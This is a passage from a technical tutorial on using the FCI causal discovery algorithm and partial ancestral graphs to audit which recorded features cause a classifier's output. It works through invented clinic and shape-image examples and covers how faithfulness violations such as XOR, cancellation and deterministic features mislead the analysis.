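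Adding background knowledge also makes circles slightly harder to interpret. FCI's rules are known to extract everything that can be learned from the independences, and researchers have extended this result to some kinds of background knowledge. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) describes it as still an open question whether the result holds for orderings of variables in general. A circle might therefore remain even when the data and the ordering together determine the mark. This calls for caution about the word "possible" but doesn't affect the arrowheads and tails.

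The edge Z ↔ Ŷ rules out any effect of the feature Z on the output, including an indirect one. Ancestry decides how an edge is drawn in the MAG, so a feature that both influences the output and shares a hidden cause with it gets Z → Ŷ instead. The double-headed edge doesn't identify the hidden cause. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) separates detecting confounding from identifying the confounder, which takes further assumptions. In the clinic, outline ↔ Ŷ would be a good reason to look for something like the scanner, but the analyst would have to find it by other means.

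### A missing edge is not irrelevance

Heart failure has a large effect on the classifier's output, even though it has no edge to the output in the clinic's PAG. Suppose 20% of patients have a chest injury, and fluid appears in 90% of patients with an injury, heart failure or both, and in 10% of patients with neither. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of patients with fluid and 20% of those without. If every patient had heart failure, 90% would have fluid and the classifier would flag 83%. If none did, 26% would have fluid and the classifier would flag about 38%. The average causal effect is about 0.45.

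The edge is missing because all of this effect passes through fluid. A missing edge means only that the pair is independent given some set of recorded variables. The feature may have no effect at all, like fever in a hospital whose classifier responds only to fluid, or it may act only through another recorded feature, as Z₁ does in the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Ŷ.

To find every cause of the output, an analyst has to follow chains of edges back from Ŷ. If every edge in a chain is an arrow (→) pointing towards Ŷ, the first variable is a definite cause. If some edges have circles but no arrowhead points backwards, the first variable is a possible cause. Heart failure is only a possible cause because the edge heart failure o→ fluid doesn't show whether heart failure produces fluid or merely shares a hidden cause with it. A doctor could settle this from medical knowledge, and the analyst could add the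 answer to the graph.

If the radiologist had not recorded fluid, the graph would have had an edge from heart failure to the output Ŷ, even with the same classifier and patients. The number of edges into Ŷ is therefore a poor measure of how many features matter.

### Directed edges and hidden confounding

Unlike an arrow in an ordinary causal graph, a directed edge in a PAG represents ancestry rather than a direct effect, as Maathuis and Colombo (2015) emphasise in *A generalized back-door criterion*. The influence may run through other recorded variables, as it did from injury to the output in the bed-rest example.

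The edge Z → Ŷ also does not rule out a hidden common cause. Zhang gives a hypothetical study of smoking in which a person's unrecorded profession influences both income and smoking. Income also influences smoking, so the MAG shows a plain arrow from income to smoking, as it would if profession influenced neither.

Some directed edges do rule out hidden confounding, and Zhang calls these visible. An edge A → B is visible if a third variable C has no edge to B and has an edge to A with an arrowhead at A. (C may also reach A through a chain of colliders, provided the last edge has an arrowhead at A and every collider on the chain is a parent of B.) In the clinic, fluid → Ŷ is visible, with chest injury as C. The bed-rest example shows why. If a hidden variable influenced both fluid and the output, injury and the output would be associated whether or not the analyst held fluid fixed, so the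 graph would have an edge between them. It has no such edge, so no hidden variable influences both fluid and the output.

Without a suitable C, the edge is invisible, and Zhang proves that some causal graph with a hidden common cause of A and B then fits equally well. His smoking study has both kinds of edge. The recorded variables are income, parents' smoking, genotype, smoking and lung cancer, and the PAG has directed edges into lung cancer from both smoking and genotype. The edge from smoking is visible, because income has an edge into smoking and none to cancer. Zhang can therefore compute the effect of smoking from the records:

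P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ_g P(cancer | smoking, g) P(g)

The sum over genotypes g is needed because visibility excludes only hidden common causes, and genotype is a recorded variable linked to both smoking and cancer. The edge from genotype to cancer is invisible. The PAG still establishes that genotype is a cause of cancer, but the difference in cancer rates between genotypes may come partly from a hidden common cause, even among people with the same smoking habits.

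In an audit of a classifier, any edge Z → Ŷ supports the claim that changing the feature would affect the classifier's output. An auditor can also estimate the size of that effect from the records, by adjusting for other features, only if the edge is visible. The three verdicts alone do not distinguish visible edges from possibly confounded ones. Sani and colleagues ran FCI in Tetrad, whose manual, in *Graph Types and Formats*, describes an optional display that draws visible edges solid and possibly confounded ones dashed.

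### No size and no sign

Even a visible edge doesn't show the size or sign of an effect. The edge fluid → Ŷ would look the same if fluid raised the share of flagged patients by 70 percentage points, raised it by one, or lowered it. When a classifier chooses among several categories, the effect may not have a single sign, because a feature can make one category more likely and another less likely.

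An analyst who wants the size of an effect has to estimate it separately, and the PAG helps show when this is possible. Maathuis and Colombo extend the usual rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed. The analyst must block every back-door path from the feature to the output, which they define as any path that does not start with a visible edge out of the feature. In the clinic, the only back-door path from fluid runs through heart failure and the outline to the output. The outline is a collider on this path, so the path is already blocked, and the effect of fluid is 0.90 minus 0.20, or 0.70. The method fails for nodules because the edge nodules o→ Ŷ is itself a back-door path and has no variable in the middle to hold fixed.

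### What PC would return instead

The PC algorithm is an older and simpler relative of FCI. It assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. It produces a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG). An edge in this graph is an arrow if it has the same direction in every causal graph that fits the data, and is undirected otherwise. A CPDAG has no double-headed edge to represent a hidden common cause.

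PC assumes that there is no hidden confounding. When that assumption holds, its graph is more informative than the PAG. When it fails, PC's graph can show false causes. Colombo and colleagues give a minimal example with three recorded variables, in which the first and third are independent of each other and each shares a hidden cause with the second. PC returns arrows from the first and third into the second, although neither influences it. If the second variable is a classifier's output, an auditor would conclude that two irrelevant features influence the classifier. The PAG instead has circles at the feature ends of both edges, which means that it doesn't determine whether either feature influences the output.

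In the clinic, PC would get both the outline and the nodules wrong. Each is associated with the output whatever the analyst holds fixed, so PC connects each to Ŷ with an edge, which must point into Ŷ once Ŷ is declared not to cause any feature. For the outline, this arrow conflicts with the data. It implies that heart failure and the output are still associated once fluid is known, but in the records they are not. A careful analyst might notice this conflict, since no graph with ordinary arrows among the recorded variables fits all the clinic's independences.

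The arrow nodules → Ŷ is false, but it produces no such contradiction because it agrees with every independence in the records. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) stresses that PC can return a coherent result even when there is a hidden common cause, so an analyst cannot rely on contradictions to reveal one.

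## Learning the graph, worked through on images of shapes

FCI learns a PAG from tests of conditional independence. It needs only a table with one row per case, a column for each recorded feature, and a column for the output. Every mark in the learned graph follows from a short argument about which variables are independent, and in a small example we can work through these arguments by hand. Sani and colleagues simulate such an example, in which a classifier sorts images of simple shapes. They built the classifier to respond to only two of the shapes, so the true causes of its output are known.

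### A classifier with known causes

The images are black and white with random noise, and each may contain a circle (C), a triangle (T), a vertical bar (V) and a horizontal bar (H), in any combination. Each letter is 1 if the shape is present and 0 if it is absent. The true label Y is also 1 or 0. These equations decide which shapes appear:

- Y ~ Bernoulli(0.4)
- C ~ Bernoulli(0.25)
- V ~ Bernoulli(expit(−1.13 + 2.3Y))
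- H ~ Bernoulli(expit(−2.64 + 3.112V + 1.5974Y))
- T ~ Bernoulli(expit(−2 + 1.3C + 2.2H))

Bernoulli(p) is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and expit(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A vertical bar appears in 76% of images with Y = 1 and 24% of images with Y = 0. Vertical bars make horizontal bars more likely, and horizontal bars and circles both make triangles more likely.

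The classifier has two parts. One is a neural network with a separate output for each shape. Sani and colleagues trained it on 2,500 images (10,000 in a 2023 draft). Separate fair coin flips determined which shapes appeared in each image, so one shape's presence was no clue to another's. On 500 further images, the network detected circles and vertical bars without error, horizontal bars with 99.6% accuracy and triangles with 97.8%.

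The other part is a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Sani and colleagues trained it to predict Y from the network's four detections, using 20,000 images that followed the equations above. With rounded coefficients, the total is:

score = −1.825 + 0.090C + 1.560H + 0.074T + 1.279V

Suppose the network detects every shape correctly and the classifier returns 1 when the probability is above 0.5, or equivalently when the score is above zero. An image with both bars scores at least 1.01. An image with a horizontal bar but no vertical bar scores at most −0.10, even if it also has a circle and a triangle, and an image with a vertical bar but no horizontal bar scores at most −0.38. So Ŷ = 1 exactly when both bars are present.

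Sani and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.89% on 20,000 images. The equations imply that the two-bar rule is right 78.1% of the time. No classifier could do better on average, because circles and triangles carry no information about Y once the bars are known.

Sani and colleagues also say the coefficients confirm that Ŷ depends only on the two bars. This is true of the verdict but not of the probability it is based on. Adding a triangle to an image with both bars and no circle raises the probability from 0.734 to 0.748. If an analyst used the probability as Ŷ, the triangle would be a genuine but very weak cause.

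For the verdict, the true causal graph is:

C → T ← H → Ŷ ← V

V → H

V ← Y → H

Adding a triangle to every image would not change any of the classifier's predictions. A ranking by association would still make triangles look important, because they appear in 62% of the images with Ŷ = 1 and in 21% of the rest.

The vertical bar does affect the classifier's output, but by less than the association suggests. The classifier returns 1 for 80% of images with a vertical bar, but if an intervention gave every image a vertical bar, the classifier would return 1 for only 72%. The first figure is higher because images that naturally have a vertical bar are more likely to have Y = 1, which makes a horizontal bar more likely too. Without a vertical bar the classifier never returns 1, so the associational contrast is 0.80 and the average causal effect is 0.72.

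The 72% figure applies if the intervention happens while the image is being made, when adding a vertical bar can still cause a horizontal bar to appear. Drawing a vertical bar on finished images would give 42%, the share that already have a horizontal bar.

### Removing edges

Sani and colleagues left the horizontal bar out of the data to imitate an analyst who hadn't thought of it. They also left out the true label. That left four variables for FCI: C, T, V and Ŷ.

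FCI starts with an edge between every pair of variables, six edges in this case, and puts a circle at both ends of each edge. It then tests each pair for independence, first holding no other variables fixed, then one, then two. As soon as some set of variables makes a pair independent, FCI removes the pair's edge and records that set as the pair's separating set.

Real data never show exact independence, so FCI needs a statistical test. Sani and colleagues used the chi-square test, which compares the number of images in each category with the number expected if the two variables were independent. It gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large under independence. FCI treats a pair as independent unless the p-value is below their threshold of 0.005. A pair can therefore lose its edge because there were too few images to detect a dependence.

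The equations give these exact percentages for the tests with nothing held fixed:

| Pair | What the test compares | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| C and V | Vertical bar in 45% of images with a circle, 45% without | Removed |
| C and Ŷ | Output 1 for 36% of images with a circle, 36% without | Removed |
| C and T | Triangle in 53% of images with a circle, 30% without | Kept |
| V and T | Triangle in 53% of images with a vertical bar, 22% without | Kept |
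| V and Ŷ | Output 1 for 80% of images with a vertical bar, 0% without | Kept |
| T and Ŷ | Output 1 for 62% of images with a triangle, 22% without | Kept |

The separating set is empty for both of the removed edges, since nothing had to be held fixed.

The other four edges also remain after the tests that hold variables fixed. For instance, among images with a vertical bar, the classifier returns 1 for 93% of those with a triangle and 65% of those without. Holding the horizontal bar fixed would make the triangle and the output independent, but the horizontal bar isn't in the data.

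One of these dependences is weak. Among images with Ŷ = 0, triangles appear in 17% of those with a vertical bar and 22% of those without. With 20,000 images the test would very probably detect this difference, but with 1,000 it would usually miss it, and FCI would wrongly remove the edge between V and T. The analyst can avoid this test because Ŷ causes no feature. If any set of variables separates two features, some set of their direct or indirect causes does too, so the analyst never needs to hold Ŷ fixed when testing two features.

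To save time, FCI at first holds fixed only variables that still have an edge to one of the pair. That is enough when there are no hidden variables, but it can fail when there are. In this example, each double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause:

Z₁ ↔ Z₂ → Ŷ

Z₁ ← Z₃ ↔ Ŷ

Z₂ ← Z₄ → Z₃

Z₁ has no influence on the output Ŷ. To make Z₁ and Ŷ independent, the analyst has to hold Z₂ and Z₃ fixed, because each is in the middle of an open path. But Z₂ and Z₃ are both colliders on the longer path Z₁ ↔ Z₂ ← Z₄ → Z₃ ↔ Ŷ, so holding them fixed opens that path, and the analyst has to hold Z₄ fixed as well. Z₄ has no edge to Z₁ or Ŷ, so FCI would not have tried holding it fixed.

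FCI deals with this problem in another round of tests. It first orients the colliders provisionally, then uses them to find a larger set of candidates for each variable, called Possible-D-Sep. This set contains everything reachable from the variable along paths on which each variable in between is either a collider or has two neighbours on the path that are joined by an edge. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) explains that if two variables can be separated at all, a subset of the candidates for one of them separates them. FCI then orients the colliders again on the edges that remain, as *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) describes.

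The extra tests can be slow and unreliable, because holding many variables fixed leaves few cases in each group. Colombo and colleagues describe a variant, Anytime FCI, that limits how many variables a test may hold fixed. Its graphs may be less informative, but their arrowheads and tails still have the correct causal meaning. The extra round removes no edges among the four variables in the shapes example.

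### Orienting the edges

FCI gets its first arrowheads from unshielded triples. An unshielded triple is three variables A – B – D in which B shares an edge with both A and D, but A and D share no edge. FCI looks up the separating set of A and D. If B is not in it, B must be a collider, because A and D would be associated unless B were held fixed if B were the middle of a chain or a fork. FCI then draws arrowheads at B on both edges.

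The shapes give two unshielded triples, C – T – V and C – T – Ŷ. The separating sets are empty, so T is a collider in both, and the graph becomes:

C o→ T ←o V

T ←o Ŷ

V o–o Ŷ

The arrowhead at T on its edge with Ŷ already means that the triangle is not a cause of the output. Circles make triangles more common, raising their share from 30% to 53%. If triangles influenced the output, the classifier should output 1 for a different share of images with circles than of images without. It outputs 1 for 36% of each group. The circle acts rather like a natural experiment on the triangle. The argument assumes that no two influences exactly cancel, which is part of the faithfulness assumption.

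The output Ŷ is known in advance to cause no feature, so each edge between a feature and Ŷ gets an arrowhead at Ŷ. T ←o Ŷ becomes T ↔ Ŷ, and V o–o Ŷ becomes V o→ Ŷ. The edge T ↔ Ŷ means that T and Ŷ have a hidden common cause, which here is the horizontal bar.

Sani and colleagues describe this background knowledge in two ways. In their main text, they say that Ŷ is not a cause of any image feature, but in their appendix, they say that Ŷ must be a descendant of the interpretable features. Taken literally, the appendix's version would make every feature a cause of the output and rule out T ↔ Ŷ in advance. The main text's version is the one to use when repeating the simulation.

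Finally, FCI applies a list of further orientation rules until none of them adds a mark. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) explains that the original algorithm had five rules, counting the one for colliders, and that these were enough to find every arrowhead the data can establish. Six later rules find the remaining tails and handle selection. None of them changes anything in the shapes example, so the final PAG is:

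C o→ T ←o V

T ↔ Ŷ

V o→ Ŷ

This agrees with the FCI results that Sani and colleagues report, in which the triangle is not a cause of the output and the vertical bar is a possible cause.

The vertical bar is a cause of the classifier's output, but we cannot infer this from the independences. Suppose the classifier responded only to horizontal bars and missed some because of noise in the images. Suppose also that the two kinds of bar were correlated only because the label influences both. The vertical bar would then have no effect on the output, but C, T, V and Ŷ would have the same independences as before.

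### Why the circle has to be recorded

If the analyst had not recorded circles, FCI would have had only T, V and Ŷ. Every pair of these is dependent, with or without the remaining variable held fixed. No edge would be removed, so there would be no unshielded triple and no collider to orient. Background knowledge would still put arrowheads at Ŷ, giving:

T o→ Ŷ ←o V

T o–o V

The triangle is now a possible cause, like the vertical bar, and more images would not change this.

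So FCI can show that the triangle has no effect on the output only by using the circle, which has no association with the output. This matters when an analyst has hundreds of features and wants to shorten the list. Keeping only the features most strongly associated with the output would discard the circle first and leave the triangle on the list, and FCI could no longer show that the triangle has no effect.

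In general, this pattern establishes that a feature Z is not a cause of the output:

- Z has an edge to Ŷ and an edge to some other feature W.
- W has no edge to Ŷ.
- The separating set of W and Ŷ does not include Z.

For the triangle, W is the circle and the separating set is empty. For the enlarged heart outline in the invented clinic, W was heart failure and the separating set was fluid. The other orientation rules sometimes lead to the same conclusion in more complicated ways.

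### Recording both bars

It might seem that the vertical bar is only a possible cause because the horizontal bar is missing. But suppose the analyst records C, T, V, H and Ŷ. Holding H fixed now makes the triangle independent of both the vertical bar and the output, so FCI removes those two edges. The circle still has an edge only to the triangle. The PAG is:

C o→ T ←o H o→ Ŷ

V o→ Ŷ

V o–o H

The triangle no longer has an edge to the output. It is still not a cause, because both of its remaining edges have arrowheads at T. The two bars, the only shapes the classifier responds to, are both just possible causes.

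To see why, suppose a printer makes the images, and heavy ink makes both kinds of bar more likely to appear. If a different classifier responded to the darkness of the ink and ignored the bars, neither bar would cause its output. Yet the five variables would have the same independences. The bars and the output would all be associated through the ink, and the triangle would depend on the other variables only through the horizontal bar.

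An analyst who looked at the data would probably reject this explanation. If shapes are detected exactly, the output is 1 if and only if the image has both bars. Ink that merely makes bars more likely would hardly produce such a perfect match. FCI cannot use this evidence because it tests only whether variables are dependent, not how they depend on each other.

Sani and colleagues accept that results can be this weak. They argue that if the data neither rule out confounding nor identify a definite cause, the analysis has not failed, but it supports only negative conclusions. In this example, the negative conclusion that the triangle has no effect is correct and useful. An auditor would still need another way to find out what the classifier does respond to.

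### What establishes a definite cause

The simplest pattern that identifies a feature Z as a definite cause of the output also uses another feature, W:

W *→ Z o→ Ŷ, with no edge between W and Ŷ

The star means that the mark at W can be anything. If W and Ŷ become independent only when Z is held fixed, their separating set includes Z, so Z is not a collider between them. The edge from W already has an arrowhead at Z. A second arrowhead at Z, on the edge to Ŷ, would make Z a collider, so the circle there must become a tail, which gives Z → Ŷ.

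A second feature that is unrelated to W can provide the arrowhead from W. In the clinic, chest injury and heart failure are independent of each other, and both have an edge to fluid. Fluid is therefore a collider between them and gets an arrowhead from each. Both are also independent of the output once fluid is held fixed, so fluid is a definite cause of the output.

This pattern also makes the edge Z → Ŷ visible in Zhang's sense, so it never appears when a hidden variable influences both Z and Ŷ, even if Z is a cause of the output.

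Background knowledge can supply the arrowhead instead. In the simulation, suppose the analyst records both bars, V and H, and the true label Y, and specifies that no shape causes the label. This is true of these images, and Sani and colleagues assume it in general. It puts arrowheads at the bars on the edges Y o→ V and Y o→ H. The label and the output Ŷ are independent given both bars, so their separating set contains V and H. Neither bar is therefore a collider between Y and Ŷ, and the edges to the output become V → Ŷ and H → Ŷ. With the same classifier and images, both bars have changed from possible causes of the output to definite ones.

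The label doesn't help in the same way if the horizontal bar isn't recorded. The label still influences the output through that bar, regardless of V, so the edge between Y and Ŷ remains and the vertical bar is still a possible cause.

Sani and colleagues mention two other kinds of background knowledge an analyst might have: that certain relations are unconfounded, and that certain features cannot cause one another. Such knowledge can make the graph much more informative, but it can also be wrong, and the data do not always reveal the mistake.

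Suppose both bars are recorded and an analyst declares that no shape causes another. The edges T – H and H – V would then need arrowheads at both ends, making H a collider between the triangle and the vertical bar. But the triangle and the vertical bar are independent only when H is held fixed, so H cannot be a collider, and the declaration is inconsistent with the data.

Suppose an analyst who has recorded only T, V and Ŷ declares that nothing hidden influences both the triangle and the output. The edge between T and Ŷ then becomes T → Ŷ, which is false. All three pairs of variables are dependent in every test, so no test could reveal the error.

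### The earlier simulation

The first version of the paper, from 2020, used a different simulation, which Sani and colleagues had replaced by September 2023. It had rectangles (R) instead of triangles, and the label was a person's response to the image, so the shapes caused the label instead of the other way round. Declaring that no shape causes the label would have been false here. The equations were:

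- U₁ and U₂ ~ Uniform(0, 1)
- H ~ Bernoulli(U₁)
- V ~ Bernoulli(1 − U₁)
- C ~ Bernoulli(U₂)
- R ~ Bernoulli(expit(0.75H + 0.5C))
- Y ~ Bernoulli(expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C))

U₁ and U₂ are unrecorded random numbers between 0 and 1. A change in U₁ that makes one bar more likely makes the other less likely. Only vertical bars and circles influence the response.

Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images and trained an image classifier, ResNet18, directly on the pixels. It was 81% accurate on 2,000 held-out images. Given this accuracy, they hoped that the network's output depended on vertical bars and circles, as the process behind the labels did, but nothing in the design prevented the network from using rectangles as well.

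The accuracy does support it to some extent. The best possible rule for these labels is to return 1 when the image has a vertical bar or a circle and 0 otherwise, and it is right 81.4% of the time. But a small effect of rectangles would barely change the accuracy. A quarter of the images have neither a vertical bar nor a circle, and on these the rule is right only 62% of the time. If rectangles led the network to return 1 for a tenth of these images, its accuracy would fall by just 0.6 percentage points, too little to notice with 2,000 test images. The rectangle would then be a cause of the output, and a graph that did not show it as one would be wrong. The later design, with its separate shape detectors and published coefficients, largely removes this doubt.

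Assume that the network did use only vertical bars and circles. Sani and colleagues left the circle out and ran FCI on H, V, R and Ŷ. Two pairs can be separated: the vertical bar and the rectangle are independent given the horizontal bar, and the horizontal bar and the output are independent given the vertical bar. The remaining four edges form a ring:

V o–o H o→ R ↔ Ŷ ←o V

The rectangle is a collider between H and Ŷ because it is not in their separating set, and the output is a collider between V and R for the same reason. Both arrowheads of R ↔ Ŷ therefore come from the data, so no background knowledge is needed to conclude that the rectangle doesn't cause the output. The vertical bar is a possible cause, as in the later simulation.

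Sani and colleagues concluded that intervening on the rectangle or the horizontal bar would not change the output. Both claims are true under the equations, but the independences establish only the claim about the rectangle. The edge V o–o H allows for the possibility that horizontal bars influence vertical bars, in which case they would also influence the output. On the usual reading of a PAG, the horizontal bar is therefore a possible cause of the output.

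They also describe the horizontal bar as independent of the label when nothing else is held fixed. But under their equations, Y = 1 for 69% of images with a horizontal bar and 81% of images without one, because U₁ links the two bars. Ruling out the horizontal bar as a cause would require the extra background knowledge that horizontal bars do not cause vertical ones.

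## Assumptions, and classifiers that break them

Given enough data, FCI guarantees that every arrowhead and tail in its graph is correct. This guarantee depends on the Markov condition and faithfulness, two assumptions that connect causes with statistics. It also requires a causal graph without cycles, reliable independence tests, correctly recorded features, and cases that were included in the data for reasons unrelated to their features. Sani and colleagues add that no feature may determine another. An ordinary classifier can break several of these conditions, often with no sign of it in the resulting graph.

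### The Markov condition and cycles

Under the Markov condition, every separation in the causal graph appears as a conditional independence in the data. If the graph includes all the hidden common causes, this means that once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything it doesn't influence. A trained classifier meets this condition because its output is a fixed function of the pixels. Once the pixels are known, the rest of the patient's file adds no information about the output. If the vendor replaces the classifier halfway through the record, the version becomes one more hidden variable, which FCI allows.

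The choice of features causes more trouble. "Fluid in the left lung" and "fluid in either lung" are associated by definition. The association needs no causal explanation, but FCI will still draw an edge between them.

A hospital can create a cycle by showing radiologists the classifier's verdict before they write their reports. Fluid in the lung influences the verdict, and the verdict influences whether the report mentions fluid. If the data has a single column for fluid, that column and the verdict influence each other. The background knowledge that Ŷ causes no feature is then also false. An analyst who imposes that background knowledge will get an arrowhead at Ŷ even for a finding that a radiologist copied from the verdict. Recording the features before anybody sees the outputs avoids both problems.

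### An output that depends on a pair of features

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) defines a distribution as faithful to a graph if its only conditional independences are those the Markov condition entails. FCI relies on faithfulness every time it removes an edge.

Consider a fraud detector that flags a payment when the buyer's country differs from the card's country. Suppose there are only two countries, coded 0 and 1, and that Z₁ (the buyer's) and Z₂ (the card's) behave like independent fair coins. The output is then Ŷ = Z₁ XOR Z₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. FCI begins by testing each feature alone:

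P(Ŷ = 1 | Z₁ = 1) = P(Z₂ = 0) = ½

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z₁ = 0) = P(Z₂ = 1) = ½

The two countries together determine the output, and changing either one always reverses it. But the detector flags half the payments whatever the buyer's country, and half whatever the card's country, so FCI removes both edges to Ŷ. It also removes the edge between the two features, which leaves a graph with no edges. An auditor would conclude from this graph that neither country matters. Holding Z₂ fixed would reveal the dependence, but FCI doesn't test a pair again after removing its edge.

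The independence is exact only for fair coins. If Z₂ is 1 with probability q, the two shares above differ by 1 − 2q. At q = 0.45 the difference is 10 percentage points, and a test with a significance threshold of 0.01 needs about 1,200 payments to detect it four times out of five. At q = 0.495 the difference is 1 percentage point, and the test needs about 117,000 payments.

*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes XOR as probably the best-known violation of faithfulness, but says such relations may be rare in nature. This is less reassuring for classifiers, since people build some systems specifically to detect a mismatch.

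Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, give a test that works even for XOR. They prove that a feature is a direct cause of the output exactly when the two are dependent given all the other features. In the fraud detector, Z₁ and Ŷ are dependent given Z₂, and Z₂ and Ŷ are dependent given Z₁, so the test finds both causes. The theorem requires every combination of feature values to be possible and no hidden variable to influence both a feature and the output.

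The test needs a lot of data, because with 20 yes-or-no features it divides the cases among more than 500,000 groups. It also requires that there be no hidden common causes, which is a larger obstacle for human-readable features. In the shapes simulation with the horizontal bar unrecorded, the triangle and the output are dependent given the circle and the vertical bar, so the test would wrongly classify the triangle as a direct cause. FCI avoided this error.

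Chen and Bhatia also propose a weaker assumption, weak faithfulness, under which the output depends on each of its direct causes whatever else the analyst holds fixed. They expect it to hold for models such as polynomial regression. But XOR is itself a polynomial, Z₁ + Z₂ − 2Z₁Z₂, so the expectation is reasonable only when the coefficients and the frequencies of the features don't happen to cancel a dependence, as they can in XOR.

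### An output that copies a feature

In the invented clinic, fluid appears in 90% of patients with heart failure and 26% of the others. Suppose the classifier now flags exactly the patients with fluid, so that Ŷ is a copy of one feature:

heart failure → fluid → Ŷ

FCI at first keeps the edge between heart failure and fluid, because they are strongly associated. Then it tests them with Ŷ held fixed. Every flagged patient has fluid, with or without heart failure, and no unflagged patient has any. Fluid doesn't vary within either group, so it can't be associated with heart failure there, and FCI removes the edge. It also removes the edge between heart failure and Ŷ, this time correctly, because the two are independent once fluid is known. The only edge left is fluid o→ Ŷ, so heart failure is unconnected in the graph, although it causes the output and is associated with both of the other variables.

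Barring tests that condition on Ŷ repairs this and, as in the shapes example, loses nothing. The edge between the features then remains, and FCI returns the correct graph:

heart failure o–o fluid o→ Ŷ

*On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) supports the same remedy with an example of four linearly related variables. The only misleading independence appears when an algorithm tests for independence while holding the last variable fixed. The paper's algorithm identifies that variable as downstream of the others, so it never runs that test and recovers the right graph from unfaithful data.

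The repair does nothing for the fraud detector, because its misleading independences appear with nothing held fixed.

A neural network that reads pixels will seldom copy a feature perfectly. Suppose it misreads fluid in 2% of patients. Heart failure and fluid are then dependent given Ŷ, so faithfulness holds again. But the dependence comes only from the misread patients, because among the rest, everyone flagged has fluid and everyone unflagged does not. With 200 patients, a test would have to detect the dependence from about four people, so it is still wise to avoid conditioning on Ŷ.

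### Influences that cancel

Uhler and colleagues illustrate cancellation with three variables. Written for two features and a classifier's numerical score, their model is:

Z₂ = a₁₂Z₁ + noise

Ŷ = a₁₃Z₁ + a₂₃Z₂ + noise

Suppose Z₁ is the severity of heart failure and Z₂ is the amount of fluid. Z₁ influences the score directly and through Z₂, and its covariance with the score is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. If a₁₂ = 0.5 and a₂₃ = 0.6, the path through Z₂ contributes 0.3. If signs of heart failure also directly lower the score, with a₁₃ = −0.3, the two effects cancel and the covariance is zero.

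FCI then removes the edge between heart failure and the score, with an empty separating set. Fluid still has edges to both and is not in that set, so FCI treats it as a collider and draws fluid ↔ Ŷ. This marks fluid as a "non-cause", although adding one unit of fluid raises the score by 0.6. Forbidding tests that condition on Ŷ doesn't prevent this error either. The error is damaging because Sani and colleagues rely on negative conclusions when the data support nothing stronger.

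The usual defence of faithfulness is that such cancellations have probability zero. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), call this perhaps the most powerful argument for the assumption. For linear models with normal noise, and for categorical variables, the parameter values that produce a cancellation occupy zero volume in the space of possible values.

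A classifier's parameters, however, are not chosen at random. Training selects them to predict the true label, and this can itself produce a cancellation. In the clinic where 20% of patients have pneumonia, 20% have heart failure, the conditions are unrelated, and either one always causes fluid, suppose the image also shows signs of heart failure. The best possible score is the probability of pneumonia given the image, which is 0 without fluid, 1 for fluid without heart failure, and 0.2 for fluid with heart failure. Its average is 0.2 both among patients with heart failure and among the others. This is because a well-calibrated score's average in any group identifiable from the image equals that group's rate of pneumonia, which is the same in both groups.

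A test based on correlation would therefore detect no association between heart failure and the score, and FCI would then classify fluid as a non-cause. Using the verdict instead of the score avoids the problem in this case. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags none of the patients with heart failure and 20% of the others, a difference that a chi-square test like the one Sani and colleagues used would detect.

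### Features that determine one another

If an analyst records both "fluid present" and "lungs clear of fluid", each column makes the other redundant, so the output is independent of either one once the other is known. FCI then removes both columns' edges to the output, leaving no link between the output and fluid. For this reason, Sani and colleagues exclude features where one value always implies a particular value of another feature, and they expect analysts to have to select features by hand.

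Such relations often arise from the way software stores categories. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, studied records of 891 passengers on the *Titanic*, splitting each categorical variable into yes-or-no columns such as "first class", "second class" and "third class". These three columns always add up to 1, so the correlation-based test they used in FCI has to invert a matrix that has no inverse. They ran FCI twice, leaving out the first column of each variable in one run and the last in the other, and merged the two graphs.

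Dropping the third column makes the arithmetic possible, but "first class" still implies "not second class". Salgado and colleagues cite the merged graph's agreement with SHAP and a decision tree as evidence for it, since both pick out sex, class and age. Those methods measure association, so they can't confirm a causal reading. Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the approach on synthetic data with a known answer.

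Treating a whole category as one variable with three values is simpler. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) explains that grouping can work in general because deterministic or XOR relations inside a group can violate faithfulness among its members without violating it between groups. It also notes that near-deterministic relations are likely among neighbouring points on a grid, which would include neighbouring pixels.

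Deleting columns is another common solution. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2025) analyses data on Algerian forest fires only after removing fire-danger indices that are calculated by formula from other measurements. It is harder to find out how much deterministic relations reduce accuracy. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of how causal discovery on time series degrades when assumptions fail, simulates influences that cancel each other to varying degrees, but leaves deterministic and XOR relations to future work.

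### Labelling errors and selective records

Suppose the radiologist in the invented clinic incorrectly records whether fluid is present for a random 10% of patients. The classifier still flags 90% of patients who really have fluid and 20% of those who don't.

| Group of patients | Flagged, with heart failure | Flagged, without heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid truly present | 90% | 90% |
| Fluid truly absent | 20% | 20% |
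| Fluid recorded as present | 89% | 73% |
| Fluid recorded as absent | 55% | 23% |

Each recorded group mixes patients with and without fluid, and heart failure helps predict which patients have it. Heart failure and the output therefore remain dependent within each group, so FCI keeps an edge between them that it would have removed if the records were correct. Adding more patients would make FCI more likely to keep this false edge.

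The error also changes the conclusions about other features. Fluid goes from a definite cause to a possible cause. The enlarged heart outline goes from a non-cause to a possible cause, because ruling it out depended on heart failure having no edge to the output. FCI has treated the actual fluid as another hidden variable, and the circles it draws are still correct but less informative.

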